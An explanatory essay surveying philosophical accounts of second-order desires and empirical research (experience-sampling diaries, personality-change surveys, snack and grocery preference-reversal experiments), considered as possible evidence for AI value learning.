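# Empirical evidence on the desires people want to be rid of

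## What it means to want to be rid of a desire

A smoker who has resolved to quit can want a cigarette and at the same time wish that the wanting would stop. This wish is about the craving itself. People describe similar wishes about their desires for alcohol, gambling, sweets and their phones. Philosophers developed a vocabulary for such wishes in the 1970s, and psychologists, economists and addiction researchers have tried to measure them with diaries, surveys, paid commitments and drugs that reduce craving. Their results bear on the old question of what it takes to serve someone's interests, and on the newer question of whether an AI system could learn from such wishes which desires its users would endorse, and not only which ones they act on.

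### Frankfurt's three addicts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he argued that persons, unlike other creatures, can want to have different desires. When Ruth, a smoker, wants a cigarette, she has a *first-order desire*, a desire for something other than a desire. Her wish not to want cigarettes is a *second-order desire*, a desire about her own desires. An *unwanted desire* is a first-order desire that the person wishes to be without, like Ruth's craving.

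Frankfurt's theory depends on a narrower notion, the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. He used *will* for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving for a while, in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. The doctor would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Ruth, in turn, might want always to act on her desire to abstain and still not mind the craving, much as a dieter can enjoy being hungry before dinner. Anyone who surveys people about their desires has to decide which attitude to ask about, because wishing one didn't want to smoke is different from wishing one could resist the desire.

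Frankfurt's best-known illustration has three people addicted to the same drug. The *unwilling addict* wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to prevail, but the craving prevails instead. The *willing addict* is just as addicted but glad to be, and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The *wanton* has the same craving, and perhaps a competing desire to abstain, but does not care which prevails. Frankfurt counted animals, young children and some adults as wantons. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university course notes on the paper, points out that on Frankfurt's account the willing addict lacks free will too, because the craving would move him whatever he wanted, and it is only luck that he approves of it. All three may take the drug equally often, so a record of their doses would not show that only the unwilling addict wants to be rid of a desire.

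The word "want" is imprecise even when it refers to first-order desires. Frankfurt pointed out that someone can want to do something without being aware of it, while believing that they don't want to, or without having any feelings about it. So a person can misreport a second-order desire because they have misjudged the first-order desire it is about.

A blog post, *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), describes a puzzle about why the unwilling addict wants to lose his craving. If he wants to lose it only because that would help him be healthy, he should also have an overwhelming wish to lose his desire for health, since he wants heroin more and the desire for health gets in the way, yet nobody pictures him like that. One way to resolve this is to separate how strongly a desire pulls on a person from how much weight the person gives it. The second-order wish then can't be worked out from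 the strength of the first-order desires. If that is right, the wish is a further fact about the person, and researchers have to look for it directly.

It is less clear that the wish to be rid of a desire should be treated as final, since a second-order desire is one more desire, and a person could have a third-order desire about it. The philosopher Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles take up this problem. In those articles, having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order attitudes and not with others, and Frankfurt's interest moves from the conditions of moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. Others, including Knobe (2024) in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, doubt that the hierarchy of desires determines how people judge someone's "true self", meaning who they think that person is deep down.

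### Attitudes that resemble a second-order desire

Ruth also wants to run a half-marathon in the spring, and smoking gets in the way. This clash between a desire and another aim is a *goal conflict*, and she could have it without any second-order desire. If she could run just as well while smoking twenty cigarettes a day, she might be glad of the craving, because it makes each cigarette more enjoyable. The wish to lose a craving can also outlast the conflict. If Ruth had quit ten years ago and never came close to a relapse, an occasional pang would threaten none of her plans, but she would still like to be rid of it.

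Regret is about the past, usually something a person did. Ruth may regret the cigarette she smoked at a wedding because it burned a hole in her dress, without thinking any worse of her craving. On another evening she may fight the craving for five hours and not smoke. She then has nothing to regret, but still has good reason to wish she had not had to fight.

A moral ranking of preferences is harder to distinguish from a second-order desire, because the same formal device can express both. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to using a single preference ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He proposed a *metaranking*, which ranks the different orders in which a set of possible actions could be put. In Sen's illustration, ranking A follows a person's own welfare, B follows their interests with any sympathy for others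 left out, C describes what they actually choose, and M is the most moral ranking. A given moral outlook might place these in the order M, C, A, B, which means that the person acts more morally than they would out of self-interest, but less morally than they should.

Sen added that a metaranking could express which preferences someone would have preferred to have, and one of his examples was the wish to like smoking less. The two uses can easily rank Ruth's possible preferences differently. She may think it morally best to prefer giving her cigarette money to charity over spending anything on herself, but have no wish to become that sort of person. She may also see nothing immoral in smoking alone on a balcony and still long to be free of the craving.

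The philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated preferences of this second, personal kind in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). Let ≻ stand for preference. Ruth's first-order preference is

smoke ≻ abstain,

and her preference among preferences is

(abstain ≻ smoke) ≻ (smoke ≻ abstain).

The two do not contradict each other, since one ranks actions and the other ranks preferences. But Jeffrey's formula does not describe a wish to lose the craving. A preference compares alternatives, while a desire has a single object and its own intensity. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from psychology. Ruth could come to slightly prefer abstaining, and so have the preference she prefers, while her craving stays as strong as ever. The economist Ji (2025) gives another example in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences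 and the Act of Choosing*. Amy may be upset that the dishes are dirty or that her husband chose not to wash them, but her complaint is about his desires only if she is upset that he dislikes washing them, even when he does so willingly.

That leaves the *ideal preference*, which is what a person says they would ideally want, as opposed to what they choose in the moment. Ruth may say she would ideally have tea on her break instead of a cigarette, just as people say they would ideally read more poetry, but she may not care whether the craving stays. Or her ideal may be to lose the craving but still enjoy one cigarette at a party now and then, with no craving in the days between.

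An ideal preference does not even settle whether someone wants temptation out of reach. Ji's model shows why. It gives the act of choosing option x from a menu A the value

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v measures how good each option is by the person's own ideal, and r(A) is the option on the menu against which the person judges the choice. Say that tea has an ideal value of 1 and a cigarette 0. If Ruth judges herself against the best option available, choosing tea earns her 0 and choosing the cigarette costs her 1. She can only lose by having the choice, and she would be glad if someone removed the cigarettes. If she judges herself against the worst option, tea earns her 1 and the cigarette 0, so she wants the cigarettes left where they are, for the pride of turning them down. Her ideal is the same in both cases. A researcher who offered her a locked cigarette case would see opposite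 responses.

### Reflective endorsement and idealised preferences

Ruth's wish is a second-order desire even if it comes at three in the morning after a coughing fit and would not last through a calm week. *Reflective endorsement*, the approval a person would give after informed, unhurried and unpressured thought, is a stricter standard.

Writers on the subject often equate second-order desires with the desires that people reflectively endorse, as the philosopher Brown (2026) does in *Recommended Selves*. Brown's own example suggests caution. A lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and truly wants to paint. Brown allows that her frustration might have arisen only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. A question can help create the attitude it seems to uncover, and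 people have not yet reflected much on an attitude that is a few minutes old.

According to several theories, what is good, or at least what is good for a person, is what that person would approve of under better conditions. The philosopher David Lewis gave a compact version in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted as Lewis 1999). He held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Lewis took valuing a thing to be a second-order desire, the desire to desire it. An addict who hates his craving therefore desires the drug without valuing it. Lewis admitted that the theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been valuable had our dispositions been different.

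In Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, what is good for a person is what an adviser would want that person to want. The adviser is the same person, but fully informed and thinking clearly about their actual situation. Railton imagined a traveller who is dehydrated without knowing it and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. His adviser would want him to want clear liquids, even if the adviser had no use for them himself. This suits Ruth's case, since a perfectly informed Ruth who never craved cigarettes could still have views about what the craving Ruth should do with her evening.

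Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, turned the same idea into a design goal. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes converge. The last condition makes second-order desires part of the AI's goal.

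Economists have a related but more modest theory called "preference purification". *The Econ within or the Econ above* describes it, very roughly, as the view that people's actual preferences are in some sense mistaken and that a corrected set is needed to track their welfare. All such theories need an account of which conditions correct people's preferences, and Franklin and colleagues note that any choice of conditions already expresses a preference about preferences. They also warn that a weak wish about one's desires should not automatically override a strong first-order desire. For example, Ruth might mildly wish that she cared less about her friends' opinion of her, and still be right to go on caring.

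### Value learning

Programmers cannot write down everything that people care about. *Value learning* is the attempt to have an AI system infer it from people's behaviour, choices or statements. When the system learns from choices, its builders assume a rule linking what people value to what they do, for example that people mostly pick what they value most but sometimes make random mistakes. The system then looks for the values that would make the observed choices most likely. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a *revealed preference*. Given Ruth's shopping receipts and that rule, the system will infer that she values cigarettes very highly.

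Recommender systems, the programs that decide what people see next on a social media feed, already make inferences of this sort on a vast scale. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for scoring a post. It multiplies the predicted chance of a "like" by one, a comment by three and a share by ten, then adds credit for the time the user will probably spend on the post and subtracts points for likely clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. It has no term for whether the user would rather not have wanted to look. Brown objects that such systems frustrate people's second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals.

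### The argument from unwanted desires to value learning

Wishes to be rid of a desire look like a natural remedy. If Ruth tells the system that she would rather not want cigarettes, it has evidence, missing from her receipts, about what she would endorse.

1. Researchers can measure wishes to be rid of a desire.
2. The measured wish is stable and the person's own, neither noise nor the product of outside pressure.
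3. What people now wish to be rid of is what they would reject on reflection.
4. A learning system can recover such wishes from data.

So such data can guide value learning.

Diaries and surveys bear most directly on the first premise, but their wording matters a lot, since some people who don't object to a desire itself will still report conflict or regret. Commitment devices, arrangements by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices, test whether a wish is strong enough for people to accept those restrictions or penalties. They don't show that the wish is to be rid of the desire, since Ruth might pay to lock up her cigarettes purely for the sake of the half-marathon.

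The second premise requires that the wish to be rid of a desire be stable and that it be the person's own. Preference reversals, in which a person ranks the same options differently as the moment of choice nears, are evidence about stability. If Ruth disowns the craving every morning and embraces it every night, anyone who sides with her morning view has to explain why it counts for more. Stability doesn't establish ownership, because a wish can last for decades and still come from other people's contempt. The useful evidence on ownership comes from cases in which stigma, illness or excessive self-restraint produces the wish. Experiments on how outsiders decide which desire is really someone's own are also relevant, mainly as a check on the researchers, who are outsiders themselves.

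The argument depends most on premise three, which is also the hardest to test because nobody has ever observed a person at the end of ideal reflection. Researchers have to rely on substitutes. People years into recovery can say whether they are glad to have lost a craving, people who have taken a drug that dulls one can say whether they miss it, and people who have left a social media platform for some weeks can say whether they want to go back. These people know something that a person in the grip of the desire does not, but they may no longer meet Lewis's standard, which requires a good judge to have vivid acquaintance with the thing judged. A person who no longer feels the pull of cigarettes may be a poor judge of what they were worth.

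The last premise is partly a mathematical question about what any system could infer from behaviour alone when willing and unwilling addicts act alike. It is also a practical question about systems that ask people what they would rather want and then use the answers. The first three premises could be true even if this one is false. Ruth's wish would then be real, her own and wise, but the system would keep recommending cigarettes.

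## How often people report desires they would rather not have

Psychologists have good figures on how often people feel desires that conflict with their goals, but no comparable figures on how often people wish they didn't have a desire. The figures on conflict come from *experience sampling*, in which participants' phones prompt them at random moments to report what they are feeling or doing, so they don't have to recall it days later.

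### The Würzburg study

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave BlackBerry phones to 208 people in and around Würzburg, Germany, and got usable data from 205. The average age was 25, and 73% were university students. For a week, the phones signaled participants seven times a day within a 14-hour window. Participants answered 92% of the signals.

At each signal they said whether they had a desire at that moment or had had one in the past half hour. If so, they picked its type from a list and answered the main questions in this order:

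1. How strong is the desire, from 0 ("no desire at all") to 7 ("irresistible")?
2. Did you try to resist it? (yes or no)
3. Did you act on it, at least to some extent? (yes or no; a few bites of a chocolate bar counted)
4. How much did it conflict with one or more personal goals, from 0 ("no conflict at all") to 4 ("very high conflict")?

Anyone who reported a conflict also chose the goals concerned from a list of 20 and rated their importance.

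Participants had a current desire at about half of the signals, and reported 7,827 desires in all. The average strength was 4.1, and 6% of desires got the top rating. Participants rated 53% of desires as not conflicting with any goal, 15% as mildly conflicting, 12% as somewhat, 11% as quite and 9% as highly conflicting. They tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they resisted. When they resisted, the estimated rate of giving in rose from 11% for the weakest desires to 26% for those they had called irresistible.

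In these data, the strength of a desire had practically no correlation with whether it conflicted with a goal, so strong desires were about as likely to conflict with one as weak desires were.

*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) used the same data and found large differences between kinds of desire. Desires for sleep and sex were among the strongest, while those for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, despite their reputation. Desires for leisure and sleep conflicted most with other goals, followed by desires for spending, sport, media use and tobacco. The goals that desires conflicted with were mostly using time well (29%), achievement (28%) and health (23%). Participants were worst at resisting media such as social networks, email and television, giving in on 42% of attempts. They were also bad at resisting the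 desire to work.

A conflict rating also depends on who gives it. Perfectionists reported more conflict than other people. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less, even though 69 outside raters judged their kinds of desire to be, if anything, slightly more problematic. Very drunk participants reported more conflict than sober ones. The order of the questions may matter too, because participants rated the conflict only after saying whether they had resisted and whether they had given in, and reporting a struggle first may have led them to report a conflict.

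### Later diary studies

Later researchers confirmed that desires and conflicts are common, but their percentages varied. Delaney and Lades (2017) had 142 people reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that 69% of the 2,059 desires in that study conflicted with a goal, compared with 47% in Würzburg. Participants tried to resist 56% of the conflicting desires and failed in 35% of those attempts. They also resisted 23% of the desires that conflicted with nothing, so resistance does not reliably indicate conflict.

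The biggest change is in how often resistance works. *Self-control in daily life* (Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2021) covered 4,462 desires from 197 people, mostly students, and added a question about whether they had any opportunity to act on the desire. For a third of the desires, they had none. When they did have an opportunity, they gave in to 58% of the desires they had tried to resist, compared with 17% in Würzburg. Part of the gap probably arises because the Würzburg figure counts some desires as successfully resisted when the person had no opportunity to act on them. Another part comes from the scale, since Milyavskaya and colleagues counted even the slightest effort as resistance.

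Resisting temptation may account for only a minority of everyday self-control conflicts. In *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, a diary study with 41,461 reports, participants had a self-control conflict at 34% of measurements, but only 7% of measurements involved holding back from a temptation. The other conflicts were about starting something or keeping at it, especially studying. A student who struggles to study may wish she wanted to, rather than wish to be rid of a desire.

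*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026), the newest large analysis, pooled four diary datasets with 559 people and 32,049 measurement occasions. People who scored high on self-control questionnaires reported weaker conflicts. They were not detectably less likely to act on desires that conflicted with a goal, but they acted more on desires that didn't, which Wenzel and colleagues call *strategic indulgence*. Two of the datasets had already been used to explore this idea. In the other two, which provided the real test, the link was about a third as large and not statistically significant, so strategic indulgence is best treated as a promising hypothesis. If it is right, low conflict can reflect good timing. For example, Ruth might smoke only on evenings when she has no run the next morning, report hardly any conflict, and still wish she didn't crave cigarettes.

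Wenzel and colleagues also converted the conflict ratings from their datasets to a common scale from 0 to 100. The averages ranged from 14 to 47, and the Würzburg average would be 27. Because the averages vary so much, the finding that about half of desires conflict with a goal can't be assumed to hold for other samples or other ways of asking.

### Goal conflict and the wish to lose a desire

Hofmann and colleagues defined conflict as the perception of some reason not to act on a desire. They did not ask participants whether they would rather not have had the desire. They came closest when they asked 69 outside raters how problematic it is for the average person to *experience* each kind of desire. But they told the raters that "problematic" meant likely to conflict with other goals, so this question was also about conflict.

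The 47% therefore doesn't measure how many desires are unwanted, and it isn't an upper or lower limit either. It includes many desires that people would want to keep. For example, a nurse's desire to sleep at four in the morning conflicts severely with her job, and she may wish it gone until her shift ends, but she would be alarmed if she never felt sleepy again. The 53% without conflict could include unwanted desires that threaten no goal, such as a former smoker's occasional craving.

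Hofmann and colleagues report that participants named "ending a dependence" 155 times among 7,573 conflicting goals, or about 2%. This is limited evidence of how often people want to be rid of a desire. Someone who picks that goal quite likely wants the craving gone, though they might only want to stop giving in to it. A smoker who wants the craving gone might instead have picked "bodily fitness" from the same list.

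Psychologists have kept the original design. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), participants again reported whether a desire conflicted with another goal, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it. These questions suit research on self-control, which the design was made for, but they don't cover whether people would rather not have the desire.

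### The New Year's Resolution Test

Many economists have assumed they already know how people feel about their own desires. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued for steering people towards healthier choices, and asked rhetorically how many people vow to smoke more or eat more doughnuts next year. Grubiak and colleagues treated this as a real question because they saw two problems with the assumption behind it. People's goals may depend on the context in which they are asked about them. And people who act against a goal may have knowingly chosen not to resist, because they value spontaneity more than self-control on that occasion. In Delaney and Lades's diary study, people did not try to resist 44% of the desires that conflicted with their goals.

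Grubiak and colleagues recruited 240 people in the UK through an online platform. To test whether context affected the answers, they first asked half of the participants to recall a meal they had especially enjoyed, and the other half to recall an effort that had been good for their health. Everyone then rated how well they recognised themselves in 32 statements, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely well"). Half of the statements favoured self-control ("I wish I took more exercise") and half favoured spontaneity ("I envy people who always eat what they like").

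Which memory people recalled made almost no difference. On a combined scale where 7 is the self-control end, the group that recalled a meal averaged 4.06 and the group that recalled a healthy effort averaged 4.08. This suggests that context has little effect on the answers, but all the participants were calm and none had tempting food in front of them.

Across the 24 statements about everyday wishes and regrets, the average score was 4.17, barely on the self-control side of the midpoint. A sizeable majority of participants leaned towards self-control, and a large minority towards spontaneity. Answers also depended on the temptation. Participants largely agreed that they should exercise more (5.2) and limit their screen time (5.0), but not that they should drink fewer sugary drinks (3.0). Asked about life in general, they endorsed sticking to long-term plans (4.9), but agreed more strongly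 that occasional treats make them happy despite being bad for their health (5.9). The sample wasn't representative, so the exact balance means little. But the result makes it hard to assume that a person who breaks a resolution wanted to be stopped, since they may have knowingly chosen not to resist.

Most of the wishes in this survey are about behaviour, such as eating more vegetables. "I wish I cared less about being in good shape" is plainly about a person's own concerns, and it averaged 3.6, not far below the midpoint. This is a wish to lose a goal, which researchers would not think to look for if they assumed that people always side with their goals against their temptations. Regret at too much self-restraint is common enough to have its own literature.

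### Wanting a different personality

Surveys on personality change are more direct, because a personality trait consists partly of what someone tends to want, such as company in the case of extraverts. In *Goals to change personality traits* (2014), the psychologists Hudson and Roberts asked people whether they wanted to change on the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Good Medicine (2015) quotes a follow-up paper in which more than 87% wanted to be more extraverted, the lowest figure for any of the five, and over 97% wanted to be more conscientious. In three daily-diary studies, Hudson and Roberts also found that these goals were distinct from people's more general motives related to the same traits.

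Hudson et al. (2018) put the usual range at about 85–95% when researchers use standard rating scales. A 2016 study cited by the British Psychological Society found that 78% wanted to improve on at least one of the five traits, which is lower than the 2014 figure for extraversion alone, so the method makes a difference. Rating scales also make it easy to say yes, and a mild wish to be a bit more organised can count the same as a lifelong ambition.

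These figures show that people readily report wishes about what they are like, but mostly they wish for more of some quality. A person who wants to be more conscientious may want stronger desires to work, weaker desires to do other things, or only a practical result such as a tidier desk.

People don't always want to change in admirable ways, so giving them the personalities they ask for would not reliably make them kinder. SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes a study of students in which most of those who scored high on "dark" traits did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and Hudson found that most wanted to become *more* Machiavellian, meaning more manipulative and cynical. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin surveyed 800 people and found them less keen to improve moral traits such as honesty and compassion than traits with no moral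 relevance.

### Pills that would alter a trait

The wish to change oneself is more concrete when a pill could do it without effort. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits from least fundamental (reflexes and rote memory) to most (kindness), with self-control exactly in the middle and motivation fifth most fundamental. Participants' most cited concern was authenticity.

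If the same holds for desires, people may refuse a drug that would remove an unwanted desire because the desire feels like part of them, or because taking the drug feels like cheating. A refusal wouldn't show that they are content with the desire. Participants' answers also depended on the wording. When an advertising line presented a drug as *enabling* the person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, the preference for altering less fundamental traits disappeared.

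Whether people see a change as a cure also affects how comfortable they are with it. According to Gizmodo, Cabrera and colleagues had 1,408 people in the United States and Canada each read about someone who takes a pill to alter one of twelve traits or abilities, such as mood or attention. *Bottom Up Ethics* reports that respondents were more comfortable with bringing someone up to the norm than with taking them above it. A smoker who thinks of craving as an illness might therefore accept a drug that another smoker, who has the same craving and dislikes it just as much, would refuse. But enhancing people's self-control is different from removing the desires they have to control, and none of the 19 traits in the 2008 studies was a craving.

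### Whether such wishes can be measured

The first premise of the argument for learning from unwanted desires was that researchers can measure people's wishes to be rid of a desire. These self-reports make that premise plausible but don't establish it. People will answer questions about their desires dozens of times a week, and their answers are connected to what they do. In the Würzburg study, people who reported more conflict over a desire also resisted it more. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to show increases in it, both in how they described themselves and in their daily behaviour. If people can report all this, they can probably also say whether they would rather be without a craving.

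No diary study has asked participants whether they would rather not have the desires they report. Adding two questions at each signal would help a great deal: "Would you rather not have had this desire?" and "Would you still rather not have had it if acting on it did no harm to your other goals?" The second question separates people who object to a desire only because it conflicts with their other goals from people who would want to be rid of it anyway. Surveys of smokers come closer than any of the diary studies because they ask about regret and the wish to quit, but quitting is a change in behavior, and many people who quit still have cravings.

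## Preferences that reverse as the moment of choice nears

Diary studies rely on people to report how they feel about a desire, while economists have mostly observed what people choose. One pattern in those choices looks a lot like giving in to an unwanted desire. On Monday someone orders fruit for Friday, but when Friday comes they take chocolate instead. Whether this is evidence that people's wishes are unstable depends on why they change their minds and which of the two choices better reflects what they want.

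### Two meanings of "preference reversal"

Psychologists often use "preference reversal" for a ranking that changes with how people are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 male students choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot.

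To explain the reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. Reversals remained common when 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions, so careless answers don't explain them. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the safer bet three times out of three but had priced the long shot higher each time. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

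The student's case is a warning about surveys, since two reasonable questions about the same options can produce opposite rankings, but it isn't evidence of an unwanted desire. Nobody in this experiment gave in to a temptation. The student's desire for the long shot did not grow as the bet came closer, and he would presumably have given both answers again the next day.

Economists who study self-control are interested in preference reversals that happen as the moment of choice nears. From here on, "preference reversal" means only this kind.

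### The present-bias model

The standard model of such reversals adds one number to the ordinary economic account of patience. Let u₀ be the enjoyment a person gets now (negative if it is a cost), u₁ the enjoyment one day later, and so on. The person values the whole sequence at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ measures ordinary patience and shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. The factor β applies equally to all future costs and rewards. If β is below 1, the person has *present bias*, which means they give immediate costs and rewards extra weight over later ones.

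Suppose a treat is worth 6 when eaten and costs 10 the day after, in discomfort or guilt. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that there is no other discounting. A week ahead, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so β halves both:

treat: 0.5 × 6 = 3, cost: 0.5 × 10 = 5.

The person declines the treat. When it is on the table, β still halves the cost but no longer the pleasure:

treat: 6, cost: 0.5 × 10 = 5.

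Now the person takes it. Neither the treat nor its cost has changed, and the person hasn't learned anything new.

More generally, with δ at 1, a person reverses whenever the pleasure is smaller than the cost but larger than β times the cost. If the cost is 10, a person with a β of 0.5 reverses for any treat worth between 5 and 10. With a β of 0.9, they reverse only for treats worth between 9 and 10, so mildly present-biased people should reverse only when the decision was close. Ordinary impatience alone can't cause a reversal, because people with a β of 1 weigh the pleasure against the cost in the same proportion from any distance, however impatient they are.

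The model does not specify whether people foresee the reversal. A fully *naive* person expects to decline the treat on the day, while a *sophisticated* person knows they will take it and may try to prevent that. Economists have estimated β from experiments and gym attendance, and some algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour are designed to infer it. But the model has no term for how people feel about their own desires, so even a precise estimate of β would not distinguish Frankfurt's willing addict from his unwilling one.

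### Experiments with snacks and work

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested the prediction on 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees thought they were simply getting a free snack. They chose between apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and spiced nuts for delivery in a week. When the snacks arrived, the employees could choose again. The researchers also varied hunger by making each visit either straight after lunch or late in the afternoon, using all four combinations of times across the two visits.

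People chose far more unhealthy snacks for immediate eating than they had in advance, as the model predicts. But hunger also affected the advance choices. People who were hungry when they ordered chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just eaten. Since their current hunger was the only relevant difference between the groups, advance choices partly reflect present appetite as well as long-term plans.

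Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes a later Dutch study in which people were more likely to switch from a healthy snack to an unhealthy one than the reverse. About half of the participants said they would choose an apple or a banana over a candy bar or a molasses waffle. Most of them did so a week later, but 27% switched to the candy bar or the waffle when the snacks were in front of them. Fewer than 10% of the people who had said they would choose an unhealthy snack switched. If people were changing their minds at random, the two groups should have switched at more similar rates.

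Many earlier experiments had used money, which is a poor test of temptation because someone who receives $20 today doesn't have to spend it today. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared choices about money with choices about work. Over several weeks, participants divided tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between an earlier and a later date, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. They showed very little present bias about money and considerably more about work, where the estimated β was roughly 0.9. This is a much milder bias than the 0.5 in the worked example. The temptation here was also to avoid something unpleasant, so someone who put off the work may have had no craving to wish away.

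### Groceries in Chicago and Los Angeles

The most informative field experiment is Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger's *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020). They ran a free delivery programme for 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods, one in Chicago and one in Los Angeles. Customers did not know that they were in an experiment. Each filled a $10 basket with $1 items from a list of 10 fruits and vegetables and 10 sweets and salty snacks. When the basket arrived a week later, the delivery person unexpectedly brought extra items and offered up to four exchanges, which could only produce baskets that the customer could have ordered originally.

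In deliveries where customers had no chance to rule out exchanges beforehand, 46% of them swapped at least one item at some point. Customers changed 203 baskets in all. The share of fruit and vegetables fell in 96 of these, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 91. So fewer than half of the changed baskets, and about a fifth of all baskets, moved towards the snacks. Swapping one fruit for another is a change of mind, but not obviously a failure of self-control. On average across all baskets, customers gave up about a fifth of one fruit or vegetable item and gained about 60 calories, or 2% of the basket. The 96 to 16 split does look like present bias, but the effect was modest and limited to a minority of orders.

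Individual customers' behavior was only moderately stable. In Los Angeles, 85 customers were offered surprise exchanges at a second delivery. Of the 34 who had swapped something the first time, 28 swapped again, but 29 of the 51 who hadn't swapped the first time also did so at the second delivery.

Customers could then commit to their next order, at no cost, by telling the staff not to offer exchanges, and 53% did. In both cities, people who had stuck to their orders were more likely to commit than people who had swapped (60% versus 44% overall). Earlier laboratory experiments had found a weak link in the opposite direction. In the one by Augenblick and his co-authors, present bias explained only about 5% of the variation in who wanted commitment.

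Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the largest self-control problems are naive, meaning they are the least aware of them. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if people who swapped were pleased with what they got and wanted to be able to swap again. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody asked customers what they expected to do or how they felt about the swap afterwards. Demand for commitment also varied with the setting, from 33% in Chicago to 78% in Los Angeles. The Chicago staff asked by phone a few days before delivery, while the Los Angeles staff asked in person right after the customer ordered, and the wording also differed.

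### Lunches in a Bavarian canteen

Not every study finds a reversal. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) had 73 students choose lunches in their college canteen once a week for three weeks. The students had €4 or €5 to spend on the full menu of about 25 dishes, and they ordered both for that day and for the same day a week later. When that later day came, they chose again without a reminder of their earlier order, and a computer picked which of their choices they got. They ate the food as soon as it arrived at the end of the session, whereas the grocery customers could keep their snacks for days.

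Danzer and Zeidler found no shift away from fruit and vegetables in meals as a whole, but individual dishes did change. Between the advance orders and the day itself, the average share of fruit and vegetables fell from 39% to 34% in the main dishes and rose from 26% to 37% in the desserts. The students seem to have made up for a heavier main dish with a lighter dessert. A researcher who had recorded only the main dishes would have reported a clear case of temptation, the opposite of what the desserts alone would have suggested.

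This matters for inferring unwanted desires from people's behaviour, because a person can break a plan for one item and still keep the goal behind it. If Ruth smokes a cigarette at lunch that she had planned to skip, then skips one she had planned to smoke that evening, a log of her broken plans would show two reversals, even though her total for the day is what she intended.

About half of the students (52%) accepted an offer to bind themselves to their order for the third week. Danzer and Zeidler report that before the offer, these students had balanced their main dishes with healthier desserts, while the others had chosen less healthy main dishes and made no significant correction. They conclude, like Sadoff and colleagues, that present-biased people are less likely to commit. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because each group had fewer than 40 students and the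 difference between the groups' dessert choices is small compared with the margins of error.

Danzer and Zeidler also gave the students a standard task about dividing money between earlier and later dates. The estimated β was 1.015, statistically indistinguishable from no present bias, and a student's result for money did not predict their result for food. So a β measured with money shouldn't be used to predict someone's food choices.

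### Impatience or difficult arithmetic

The money experiments also have a more basic problem. People typically demand a lot of compensation for waiting a month, but not nearly twelve times as much for waiting a year. Economists call this pattern *hyperbolic*, and many have taken it as evidence of present bias. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) argue that most of it arises because delayed payments are hard to value. When people find this hard, they don't adjust their answers enough for the length of the delay, so they look too impatient over short delays and too patient over long ones.

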